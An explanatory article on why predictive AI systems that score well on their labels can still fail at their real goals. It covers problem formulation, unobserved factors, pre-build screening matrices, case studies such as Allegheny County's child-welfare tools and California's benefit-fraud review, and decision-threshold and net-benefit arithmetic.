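# Problem formulation errors and unobserved factors: why AI performance falls short of task success, and how to find out before deployment

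## The difference between model performance and task success

*Model performance* is how closely an AI system's outputs match the labels or checks that developers use to judge it. *Task success* is whether using the system brings about the result people wanted, such as finding the patients who need extra care, stopping fraudulent payments or keeping pupils from failing a year. A model may predict very accurately and still leave the people it was meant to help no better off.

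Research repeatedly finds two reasons why a model can score well and still fail at its task. One is an error in *problem formulation*, the choices that turn a practical goal into something a system can compute: what to predict or optimise, for whom, from which data and for which decision. The other is an *unobserved factor*, which affects the outcome or the right decision but is not among the system's inputs.

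### From the goal to the result

A hypothetical school district has 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom would fail the year without help. It has 100 tutoring places and wants to use a model to help fill them. Choosing pupils at random would reach about 10 of those 100 pupils. Perfect prediction would reach all of them, so prediction seems very useful.

The path from the district's goal to its end-of-year results has seven steps, and each has its own way of going wrong.

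| Step | In the district | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer pupils fail, and they learn what the year was for | The system's objective leaves out something the district values (an omitted payoff) |
| Decision | Who gets the 100 places | The pupils most likely to fail may not be the ones tutoring helps most |
| Target variable (the recorded quantity a model learns to predict) | Pass or fail in past years' records | The record is only a proxy, a stand-in for learning; past tutoring changed some of the outcomes (decision dependency); some outcomes exist only for pupils who received a certain decision (selective labels) |
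| Inputs | Grades, attendance, earlier test scores | Poor sleep or stress affects results and appears in no file |
| Output | A risk score for each pupil | The scores contain too many errors for the purpose |
| Action | Staff offer places to the 100 highest scorers | Staff ignore the list, or pupils stay away |
| Result | The number who fail in June | Nobody checks it against what would have happened anyway |

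Developers take the score at the output step, by comparing the model's outputs with the target variable in records they kept out of training, but success is decided in June. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes how the usual assumptions reduce the question of whether a policy is desirable to how well a model predicts a single outcome. They also leave out the choice of which actions to make available. In the paper's example of pretrial detention, the options of release, bail or jail omit text-message reminders of court dates and help with transport. The district could likewise ask whether tutoring is the right remedy before asking who should get it.

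Real school systems have tried something close to this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for which an observational study suggested weak or null effects on pupils' success. That study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025), questions how much individual predictions add where deep inequality drives the outcomes. At Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The difference cannot be attributed to the quality of the predictions, because Georgia State tested a whole advising protocol and the two studies differ in design. In both places, researchers had to study outcomes to find out whether students had benefited, because accuracy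 figures could not have shown this.

### Notation

Five symbols are enough to describe the chain. They follow *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of the stand-in labels that predictive models use.

- $X$: the inputs, such as grades and attendance.
- $Z$: the unobserved factors. A person may know some of them, as when a teacher has heard that a pupil's parents are separating.
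- $D$: the decision. Here $D = 1$ if a pupil gets a tutoring place and $D = 0$ if not.
- $Y$: the recorded outcome, which serves as the target variable.
- $Y^*$: the outcome people care about, which often no one can record directly.

A model turns $X$ into a prediction $\hat{Y}$, and its score measures how well $\hat{Y}$ agrees with $Y$. Task success depends on $Y^*$ after someone has acted on $D$. Guerdan and colleagues therefore split the work into a measurement step, in which developers choose a $Y$ to represent $Y^*$, and a prediction step, in which the model learns to predict $Y$ from $X$. Ordinary tests can cover only the prediction step, because $Y^*$ is missing from both the training data and the held-out data. Liu and colleagues note that typical datasets also omit $D$, even where earlier decisions helped to produce $Y$.

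A model can score well without helping any pupils. If it predicted that all 1,000 pupils in the district would pass, it would be 90% accurate, because only 100 would fail, but it would fill no tutoring places. A model that identified exactly the 100 pupils who would fail would have a perfect score, but all of them would still fail if the tutoring were useless.

### How a goal turns into a target variable

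*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) examines how a company formulated a data science problem. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm and conducted more than 50 interviews there. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor or thin credit histories who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

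Nobody had a measure of lead quality, so the business team defined a good lead as "financeable", meaning that a dealer could finance it. Dealers differ in whom they approve, so the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers shared their approval decisions, and the data scientists judged that they had too little data. The team then turned to credit scores, which CarCorp held for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. According to market analysis and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the task became sorting leads into those above 500 and those below. Passi and Barocas call the result "a chain of proxies": credit score stood in for dealer decision, dealer decision for financeability, and financeability for quality.

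The model failed even at this reduced task. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the cut-off, and the best accuracy was slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying credit bureau data, but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first, and decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

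Passi and Barocas chose this one project because the work of formulation was easy to see in it, but they report similar dynamics in the firm's other projects. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage* and found the same habit. The data scientists built target variables from whatever data they had, weighing validity against concerns such as simplicity and predictability. They sometimes replaced a target that proved too hard to predict, which can raise the score while moving $Y$ further from $Y^*$.

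### What more data can and cannot fix

When a system disappoints, the usual request is for more data. Whether that will help depends on the cause, and for a model scored by squared error the reason fits on one line:

$$E[(Y-\hat{Y})^2] = E\big[(E[Y\mid X]-\hat{Y})^2\big] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

$E$ stands for an average over people, and $E[Y\mid X]$ is the best possible forecast of $Y$ from the inputs. The first term on the right is the distance between the model's forecast and the best one. The second is the variation in outcomes among people with identical inputs.

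Suppose that of every ten pupils with the same grades and attendance, three fail. The best forecast gives each of them a risk of 0.3. A model trained on a few dozen such files might estimate 0.2 or 0.45. With thousands of files, a flexible enough model will settle close to 0.3, and the first term shrinks towards zero. The second term stays at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 however many files are added, because nothing in them distinguishes the pupils who fail from those who pass. *Unobserved factors* contribute to this second term. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) traces part of it to features that researchers could have measured but did not. Reducing it requires recording new features for each pupil, whereas inaccuracy can be reduced by adding more pupils. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, therefore object to calling such error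 irreducible without specifying what information is available.

CarCorp had plenty of data, having processed close to two million leads in 2017, but it lacked credit information for some applicants. Two applicants could match in age, income and housing payment but have very different credit scores, and a dealer would finance one and turn away the other. Where the company had credit-score ranges, adding them as an input improved its predictions of who could get finance.

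*Formulation errors* do not appear in the equation, which contains no $Y^*$. If the district trains on a $Y$ that misrepresents learning, extra records only make the model better at predicting the wrong target. Held-out test data will not expose the mistake either. Passi and Barocas explain that when the same process has mislabelled both the training and the test data, the metrics reflect the model's ability to predict the label, and nobody can tell when the model is wrong about the world. If CarCorp's classifier had worked, its accuracy would have looked excellent, and the company would have recommended no one with a score under 500, even though some dealers might have financed some of those people.

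A thought experiment called the Oracle Test helps to distinguish formulation errors from other errors. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, credits it to Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts $Y$ perfectly and consider which concerns remain, since better prediction cannot resolve them. In the district, there are two: a pupil may pass without learning much, and some pupils who are predicted to fail may fail even with tutoring.

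The causes can overlap in practice. A teacher's private knowledge of a pupil is an unobserved factor for the model, and if it also influenced who got tutoring last year, it distorts the recorded outcomes too. A bad score is also not enough to identify its cause. At CarCorp, the data scientist blamed the data, while the business analyst blamed the population, arguing that people have thousands of reasons for bad credit, most of which cannot be captured.

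### How often deployed systems fall short

CarCorp stopped before it released anything, but Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, studied systems that did reach the public. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies maintained by journalism professionals, they collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the harm. They criticize policymakers and scholars for debating whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse without asking whether it works, which they call the functionality assumption.

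Some of the failures they describe begin before any code is written. They argue that predictive policing is impossible in practice because accurate data on when and where crimes occur do not exist; the available records also reflect who reports crimes and where police patrol. Other failures come from design choices. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for British visas, the testing company ETS ran voice recognition over 58,459 tests and classed 58% as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate the results, began cancelling visas. Experts later gave estimates of the method's error rate ranging from 1% to 30%.

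Because Raji and colleagues selected only cases of failure, their 283 cases give no failure rate. Models have also improved greatly since 2022, which reduces inaccuracy but does not fix a badly chosen $Y$. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced their taxonomy for general-purpose systems and warned that some functionality problems may appear only in realistic use.

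In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern that a team could spot before building anything. They gathered 478 accounts of harm, excluded deliberate misuse, and merged similar incidents into 261 cases. They then added about 64 widely used applications, such as Siri and Alexa, and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774 cases. They rated each case on how much expertise the task requires and how well a model must perform to be valuable to people. A team of five then worked out possible causes for each case.

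They found that many of the harm cases needed high performance, but the systems often reached only moderate or good performance. (Moderate performance is clearly better than chance but comes with frequent errors.) They attribute the gap to poor data, unrealistic problem formulation, or missing factors critical to the task. Face recognition, for example, works very well for unlocking a phone, which only requires matching one face to one stored record. Police surveillance requires picking a person out of many, in lighting, weather and camera angles that the model does not account for, and the errors have led to wrongful arrests. The team turned its findings into seven matrices for screening proposals.

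The finding is plausible but imprecise. Only a third of the 774 cases involve harm, and Saxena and colleagues write "many" and "often" without a count for each cause, so a builder cannot tell whether missing factors do more damage than bad formulations. They also took cases from the same journalists' database as Raji and colleagues, and from that earlier paper itself, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

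In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers on the traits an AI system should have for particular job tasks. They then had a language model read news reports of workplace incidents and judge whether the system showed the opposite trait and whether the incident would have happened anyway. By these judgments, the mismatch caused 179 of the 214 incidents they could match to a task. Most often, workers wanted a system that was precise, insightful or personal, and the system in the incident was basic, simple or general. The count depends on a language model's causal reading of press coverage, and the traits are broad. "Too basic" could describe a wrong target variable, a missing input or a weak model.

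## Screening a proposed system before it is built

A team can abandon a bad proposal most easily before it has collected data or signed a contract. Saxena and colleagues designed their seven matrices for use at that stage. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid, and the team places its proposal on the grid by making two judgements, such as how well the model is likely to perform and how well it needs to perform. Red cells mark the highest risk, pink and yellow cells mark lower levels, and uncoloured cells mark low risk. A red cell is a prompt to change the design or the use, but it does not oblige the team to stop.

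The team first writes down the task the system will support, what the model will infer, and what data it will learn from. In the school district, the task would be offering tutoring places, and the model would infer a pupil's chance of failing the year from past school records. The team then works through three core matrices, using four supporting ones when it is unsure of a core rating.

| Matrix | Question | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Riskiest corner |
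|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core** | | | | |
| Required performance | Will the model do the task well enough to be worth having? | Expected performance | Minimum required performance | Low expected, high required |
| Disparate performance | Will it work equally well for different groups, where that matters? | Expected disparity | Importance of avoiding disparities | Large gaps that matter a lot |
| Cost of errors | Will it perform well enough to keep the harm from mistakes small? | Expected performance | Severity of an error's consequences | Frequent, severe errors |
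| **Supporting** | | | | |
| Data quality | How good are the data, and how much does that matter for this task? | Actual quality | Tolerance for low quality | Poor data, low tolerance |
| Model unobservables | What do the data leave out, and what will that do to the model? | Importance of the unobserved factors | Expected impact on performance | Important factors, high impact |
| Expectation of errors | How often do users expect mistakes, and can the task bear them? | Expected error frequency | Tolerance for error | Frequent errors, low tolerance |
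| Error detection and mitigation | How hard is it to notice a mistake and put it right? | Ease of detection | Effort to mitigate | Hard to notice, laborious to fix |

Saxena and colleagues use "performance" to mean how well a model does a task that meets a human need, which is broader than accuracy against labels. If a model's accurate predictions are irrelevant to the decisions social workers have to make, its performance is low.

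### Placing a proposal on the grids

The required performance matrix is based on the fact that the same technology can be good enough for one job and useless for another. Speech recognition with frequent errors is adequate for a voicemail transcript, because the reader can usually work out the meaning, but a court transcript needs the exact words. The cost of errors matrix compares the same expected performance with the harm a mistake would do. Errors may be acceptable if they are frequent but mild, as when a Spotify listener skips an unwanted song, or severe but rare. If errors would be both frequent and severe, a team can try to reduce either their frequency or their severity. Warehouse operators made robots' errors rarer by keeping floor plans fixed and limiting foot traffic, while investment banks spent heavily on containing the damage from algorithmic trading.

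Differences in performance between groups also matter more in some uses than in others. Machine translation is worse for less widely used languages because developers have less parallel text to train on, and users mostly expect that. A clinical tool that works worse for one racial group is much more serious. Redesign sometimes removes the problem. For example, a system that mislabelled female doctors as nurses could label everyone in both jobs a "medical professional".

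The data quality matrix is the simplest of the supporting matrices. A flood forecast can still work with a few missing weather reports, but a system that looks for defects on a production line needs consistently good data. The matrix for unobserved factors is harder to use because its axes are difficult to tell apart. One rates how serious it would be to overlook the missing factors, and the other rates how much their absence would degrade the model. A factor that is crucial to a diagnosis, such as a patient's genetic history, will usually score high on both, and a music listener's passing mood will score low on both. Most proposals will therefore fall near the diagonal, where the matrix adds little to a plain list of the missing factors.

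The last two matrices concern how an imperfect system affects the people who work with it. Saxena and colleagues attribute the failure of a widely used sepsis alarm from the health-records company Epic partly to false positives that caused alert fatigue among clinicians. Their example of errors that are hard to find and fix is a legal motion drafted by ChatGPT. A lawyer has to verify every citation and argument, which can take as much time as the draft saved.

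The district's tutoring proposal would probably do well on most of these grids. Even a model with many errors could improve on choosing pupils at random, and a wrong choice gives a place to a pupil who would have passed anyway. The proposal would do worst on error detection, because a teacher may notice an odd name among the 100 on the list but is unlikely to go through the 900 left off it. If the district then used the same scores to hold pupils back a year, a mistake would make a child repeat a year unnecessarily. The same model, with the same data, would have to perform far better for the proposal to be acceptable.

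### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool and Hello Baby

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has two models that differ in much this way. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff on the child protection hotline decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. According to Allegheny County (2019), the tool uses hundreds of data elements to predict how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Call screeners began using the first version in August 2016, and the county introduced a second in December 2018. According to Saxena and colleagues, a score above a threshold requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it through a separate process.

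Hello Baby is a programme for families with newborns. Its model is also trained on public administrative records to predict foster care placement, in this case by the age of three, but the county uses it to decide which families to approach with an offer of help. The programme has a universal tier and two tiers of additional support. Families can enter those two tiers by referring themselves, being referred by a doctor, midwife or other professional, or being identified by the model. Allegheny County (2020) states that families can leave or return at any point.

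The two models have very different results on the matrices. A false alarm from the screening tool could contribute to separating a family unjustly, and a missed case could end in a child's death, so Saxena and colleagues judge that the tool needs excellent performance, which they do not think it can reach. The records are sparse, often out of date and shaped by earlier workers' biases, and they over-represent low-income and minority families. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania also widened the category of people who must report suspected abuse, which made the training data inconsistent. Hotline workers are judging whether a child is safe now, and much of what they consider is not in the data.

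Hello Baby's model relies on the same flawed records and can't observe many of the same factors. But a family the model wrongly selects can decline the offer, and a family it misses can still use the universal tier. Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate performance is enough for Hello Baby, and that the county could have foreseen the screening tool's problems before building it.

Their argument about Hello Baby is convincing on severity, but they understate the consequences of its errors. They write that a false positive only sends a family unnecessary information. The model's developers, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), explain in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* that maltreatment is uncommon even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits, so a programme has to serve many families to reach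 the few it is meant to help. Each false positive adds to that cost. A family the model overlooks keeps the universal services but may miss the more intensive support unless someone else refers them.

The verdict on the screening tool also doesn't account for the risk that existed before it. Saxena and colleagues sensibly set out to test whether an AI system frequently adds to existing risk, but none of the seven matrices has an axis for that existing risk. Before the tool, hotline staff decided whom to investigate without a score, and they made mistakes. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county introduced the tool to make these decisions more accurate and consistent, and commissioned Stanford University to evaluate its effect on them. Two outside ethicists found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was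 more accurate than earlier approaches. A team that looks only at the red cell will miss that a model well short of excellent can still improve on people working without it.

A system's effect also depends on whether staff act on its scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on history and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision. The study found no principled resistance to such tools. If hotline staff behave the same way, both the harm from a poor model and the benefit from a good one will be smaller than their ratings imply.

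Hello Baby did not replace the screening tool, although Saxena and colleagues present it as the county's lower-risk alternative after the tool had caused harm. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool in the present tense and mentions help given to other places considering similar models. The page also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the county's 2019 account gives the target as foster care placement. These differ because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and placement depends partly on the agency's own decisions. Anyone screening a proposal should ask which recorded quantity the model will predict, because a public description may name the goal instead.

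### Fraud Detect and CLEAR

Both systems in the second pair come from Thomson Reuters. Financial firms use CLEAR to find unusual transactions and block them or hold them for a professional to review. It works from fairly clean transaction records and will miss some new kinds of fraud, but Saxena and colleagues consider moderate performance sufficient, as it is for an email spam filter. Fraud Detect applies the same idea to claims for public benefits. It draws on administrative records, credit reports, housing records and social media, and it can lead an agency to deny or suspend a claim. It lacks facts that a civil servant would consider, such as a recent change in someone's circumstances or their efforts to find work. The people it wrongly flags may have no other income, so Saxena and colleagues judge that it needs excellent performance, which they think it cannot achieve.

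To support this, they write that Fraud Detect denied more than half of legitimate claims in California and left about 600,000 vulnerable people without essential services. *The 2022-23 Budget*, a 2022 brief from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, gives a different account. California's Employment Development Department hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters business, in December 2020 to review nearly 10 million pandemic unemployment claims. The review flagged 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent. The department stopped payments on all of them without warning, and claimants had to verify their identity to get their accounts reopened. At least 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate.

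"More than half" is therefore the share of *flagged* claims that were legitimate (600,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 55%). The review flagged a much smaller share of all *legitimate* claims. If the roughly 8.9 million unflagged claims were all legitimate, there were 9.5 million legitimate claims in total, and the review flagged about 6% of them. Undetected fraud among the unflagged claims would raise that percentage, but it would exceed half only if fewer than 1.2 million of the 10 million claims were legitimate.

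Even by the corrected figures, hundreds of thousands of legitimate claims lost payments. The correction also shows why a team should ask for both percentages. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool leaves about 94% of honest claimants alone, even if most of the people it flags are honest.

The earlier manual system had also worked poorly. A team appointed by the governor had found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. Their checks had helped to create a backlog that peaked at 1.7 million claims. Up to 500,000 of the 1.1 million claims that the Pondera review flagged may have been fraudulent. That is a far better rate, although the comparison is loose because fraud had surged in a temporary federal programme. The tool may well have identified fraud much better than staff did and still caused great harm, because the department cut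 off payments before checking the flagged claims. Reviewing those claims quickly while payments continued would have reduced the harm without any improvement in the model.

The two products are also less distinct than the comparison suggests. California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) lists Pondera and CLEAR together as the Thomson Reuters platform the department uses for unemployment and disability insurance. The difference between the safe case and the dangerous one is how the tool is used, so a company's success with banks is weak evidence that its tool will suit a benefits office. The department reported that the Thomson Reuters tool had all eight features on its checklist and had prevented 21,837 fraudulent claims in the first eleven months of 2023, but neither figure includes the honest claimants it delayed. In 2022, the Legislative Analyst's Office had recommended that the legislature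 reject the contracts for this software, partly because the state had by then begun verifying claimants' identities automatically.

### How far to trust the ratings

All of these ratings are retrospective. Saxena and colleagues tried the matrices on six systems whose outcomes they already knew, and someone who knows that a tool drew years of criticism can easily place it in a red cell. They had also derived the matrices from similar cases, so a good fit is to be expected. During development, about 20 academic researchers, five data scientists and three designers gave feedback, and the team tested the matrices against counterexamples. This is a reasonable check on whether experts find the questions sensible, but it cannot establish whether the answers would have distinguished good proposals from bad ones in advance.

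In a stronger test, teams would rate proposals before development, put the ratings away, and compare them with the results a few years later. Two teams should also rate each proposal separately, because words like "moderate" and "excellent" have no fixed meaning on these grids. Saxena and colleagues settled disagreements over their own labels through discussion, so their work doesn't show how often two teams would choose the same cell. They deliberately left the cells loosely defined so that teams could interpret them in context, but this also means an enthusiastic team can talk its proposal into a safer cell.

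Ratings also go out of date. In a third comparison, Saxena and colleagues looked at a bot that published entertainment articles on the website Gizmodo without human review and got the order of the *Star Wars* films wrong. They wrote that language models lack the common-sense understanding of time needed to get this right. Current models can order the films easily. The other case in the comparison is less dated. At the language-learning company Duolingo, experts often pick the best three of ten sentences that a model generates, so the model never had to be right every time. Teams should record the date and the model with each rating of expected performance, and repeat the rating as time passes or the model changes.

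The Situate AI Guidebook, published in 2024, takes another approach to the same early stage. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues developed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates as a set of questions for discussing a proposed public-sector system. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and model, and the agency's capacity to govern it. The two projects overlap on goals and data, and Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University worked on both.

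The guidebook is wider in scope, because none of the seven matrices is devoted to law or governance. In California, for instance, someone had to decide whether a flagged claimant would get notice before losing payments. An agency using the matrices would rate the severity of that decision but would not be prompted to consider who makes it or whether the law allows it. The matrices do make it easy to compare two uses of one model, whereas a long discussion can end without a clear comparison. A public agency could sensibly begin with the guidebook's questions and then use the matrices to compare the versions of the proposal that remain. Whichever it uses, it should follow a rating such as "needs excellent performance" with an estimate of how many errors of each kind it can accept.

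### How common the causes are

People who build AI systems tend to blame failures on how the problem was defined, so a screening team might look there first. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience. It lists five root causes, beginning with stakeholders who misunderstand or miscommunicate what problem the AI needs to solve. The technology site TechSpot reported this as the most common of the five. For example, a manager might ask for a model to set a product's price when the business needs the price that brings the greatest profit margin. The other causes include poor data, too little investment in infrastructure and technology that is not mature enough for the task.

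The interviews are good evidence that experienced builders often see formulation errors, but they don't show how often such errors make a project fail. RAND interviewed technical staff, who may be quicker to notice a manager's confusion than their own, and executives might have given a different list. The widely repeated claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail comes from what RAND calls "some estimates", not from the interviews. Saxena and colleagues give 85%, citing an article on the Forbes website.

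Direct observation gives some support to the builders' account. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* reports that Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues followed AI projects at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Karunakaran traces the shortcomings to the earliest dealings between developers and other employees. Watching projects unfold avoids some distortions of memory, but the study covered only one company.

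The largest figure comes from De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, who attributed 179 of 214 workplace incidents, about 84%, to a mismatch with what workers wanted. Their method makes that figure less informative than it looks. They began with 1,256 incidents from a public database, used the language model GPT-5 to identify 286 that happened at work, and kept only the 214 that involved at least one of the job tasks in their survey. If none of the 72 workplace incidents they dropped involved a mismatch, the share would fall to 63%.

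The definition of a mismatch is also broad. The survey used twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical and imaginative, and an incident could count if the system had a single wrong trait on a single task. The vaguest mismatch, a system that was too "basic", appeared in 59% of the mismatched tasks. Some narrower findings are more useful to a screening team. In legal work, the main problem was "imaginative" systems, which often meant systems that invented case references. In human resources, the main problem was systems that made fast, final decisions without explaining them.

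Two researchers checked the language model's causal judgements on 100 incidents and agreed with them closely, with an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But they were reviewing answers the model had already given, which makes agreement easier.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute about 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design decisions. They inferred this from a survey of 197 other developers, not from examining how the systems were designed. The survey asked which traits developers would prefer for each task, and the researchers held developers responsible where those preferences differed from the workers'. The results show that developers and workers often want different things from a system, with developers leaning towards speed and efficiency. A team can check for the same problem by asking its own developers and the system's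 future users the survey's questions before either group sees a prototype.

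## Working out how well the system must perform

A team can turn a rating such as "needs excellent performance" into a number of acceptable errors only if it knows how common the outcome is and how serious each kind of mistake is. It can calculate this number before building anything, using the performance it hopes for, and again after measuring the real performance.

### From error rates to numbers of pupils

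Suppose the district's model has a *sensitivity* of 70%, meaning it flags 70% of the pupils who would fail. Its *specificity* is 80%, meaning it leaves alone 80% of those who would pass. For 1,000 pupils, those rates give the following numbers.

| | Would fail | Would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 28% of the flagged pupils (70 of 250) would fail. This share, the model's *positive predictive value*, is low because passing pupils outnumber failing ones by nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false flags. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 60% of flags would be right in a district where 300 pupils in 1,000 would fail, and about 7% in a district where only 20 would. A buyer therefore needs to know the local *base rate*, the share of people who have the outcome,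 to interpret a vendor's error rates.

The flags are still informative. A flagged pupil has a 28% risk of failing, compared with 10% for a pupil chosen at random and 4% for one the model did not flag. Whether that is enough depends on what the district does with flagged pupils.

### The risk at which acting becomes worthwhile

Let $p$ be a pupil's chance of failing. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on a pupil who would have passed (a false positive), and $C_{FN}$ the cost of not acting on one who would fail (a false negative), each compared with the right decision for that pupil. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The two are equal when $p$ reaches the *action threshold*:

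$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Above $p^*$, acting has the lower expected harm. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a failed year. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold a person would choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

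If the district considers a missed pupil 19 times as bad as an unneeded offer of help, $p^*$ for the offer is 1/20, or 5%. If it considers needlessly making a pupil repeat the year as bad as wrongly moving one up, $p^*$ for repeating is 50%, and many parents would set it higher.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works, because $C_{FN}$ is the benefit that a missed person loses. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that, in 1% of patients, causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. If tutoring had no effect, $C_{FN}$ would be zero and no level of risk would justify offering it.

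### Net benefit

*Net benefit* combines the counts and the threshold in one figure. For $n$ people, with $TP$ true positives and $FP$ false positives, it is:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to a trader's profit, where true positives are income, false positives are spending in a foreign currency, and the threshold sets the exchange rate. They recommend comparing any model with two simple policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. The table shows this comparison for the district, assuming for now that it has no limit on places.

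| Action threshold | Act on the flags | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (optional offer of help) | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 15% (a more demanding form of help) | 0.038 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 50% (repeating the year) | −0.110 | −0.800 | 0 |

At 5%, the model scores 0.070 − 0.180 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.061. Compared with offering help to everyone, this gain is equivalent to reaching about eight more failing pupils per 1,000, or avoiding about 150 unneeded offers. The gain is small, so a district could reasonably offer help to everyone if the model were expensive to run. At 50%, the same flags do more harm than good, because for every 1,000 pupils the district would rightly hold back 70 and needlessly hold back 180.

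Using the flags is better than both simple policies only if the threshold lies between 4%, the risk in the unflagged group, and 28%, the risk in the flagged group. Outside that range, both groups are on the same side of the threshold, so the same decision is best for both. A team can use the same calculation to set a *required performance*. If sensitivity stays at 70% and the threshold is 50%, the model must flag fewer than 70 of the 900 passing pupils, which requires a specificity above 92%. If a needless repeat is four times as bad as a missed one, the specificity must exceed 98%.

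If the model produces risk scores, the district can instead flag fewer pupils for the harsher action. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard result that the best cut-off is the action threshold, provided the scores are *calibrated*. Calibrated scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that 30 of every 100 pupils with a score of 30% go on to fail. Acting only on pupils whose calibrated risk exceeds 50% cannot do more harm than good on average, though the model may find few such pupils or none. Calibration needs to be checked separately from how well the model ranks people. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told that his risk was 4% and would decline a biopsy.

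Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model performs well enough. The district's model is 79% accurate, while predicting that everyone will pass is 90% accurate. This 11-point gap matches the −0.11 in the last row of the table, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which assumes a threshold of 50%. A team that judged the model by accuracy would reject it even for optional offers, where it does some good. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

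The comparison is complicated by the district having only 100 tutoring places for 250 flagged pupils. Picking 100 of them at random would reach about 28 who would fail, and picking the 100 with the highest model scores should reach more. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of places is fixed, ranking models by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by the share of chosen pupils who would fail. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, provides a method for calculating net benefit when resources are limited.

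### The Epic Sepsis Model

The same arithmetic applies in hospitals that use the Epic Sepsis Model, the alarm that Saxena and colleagues linked to alert fatigue. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model's first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis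 prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

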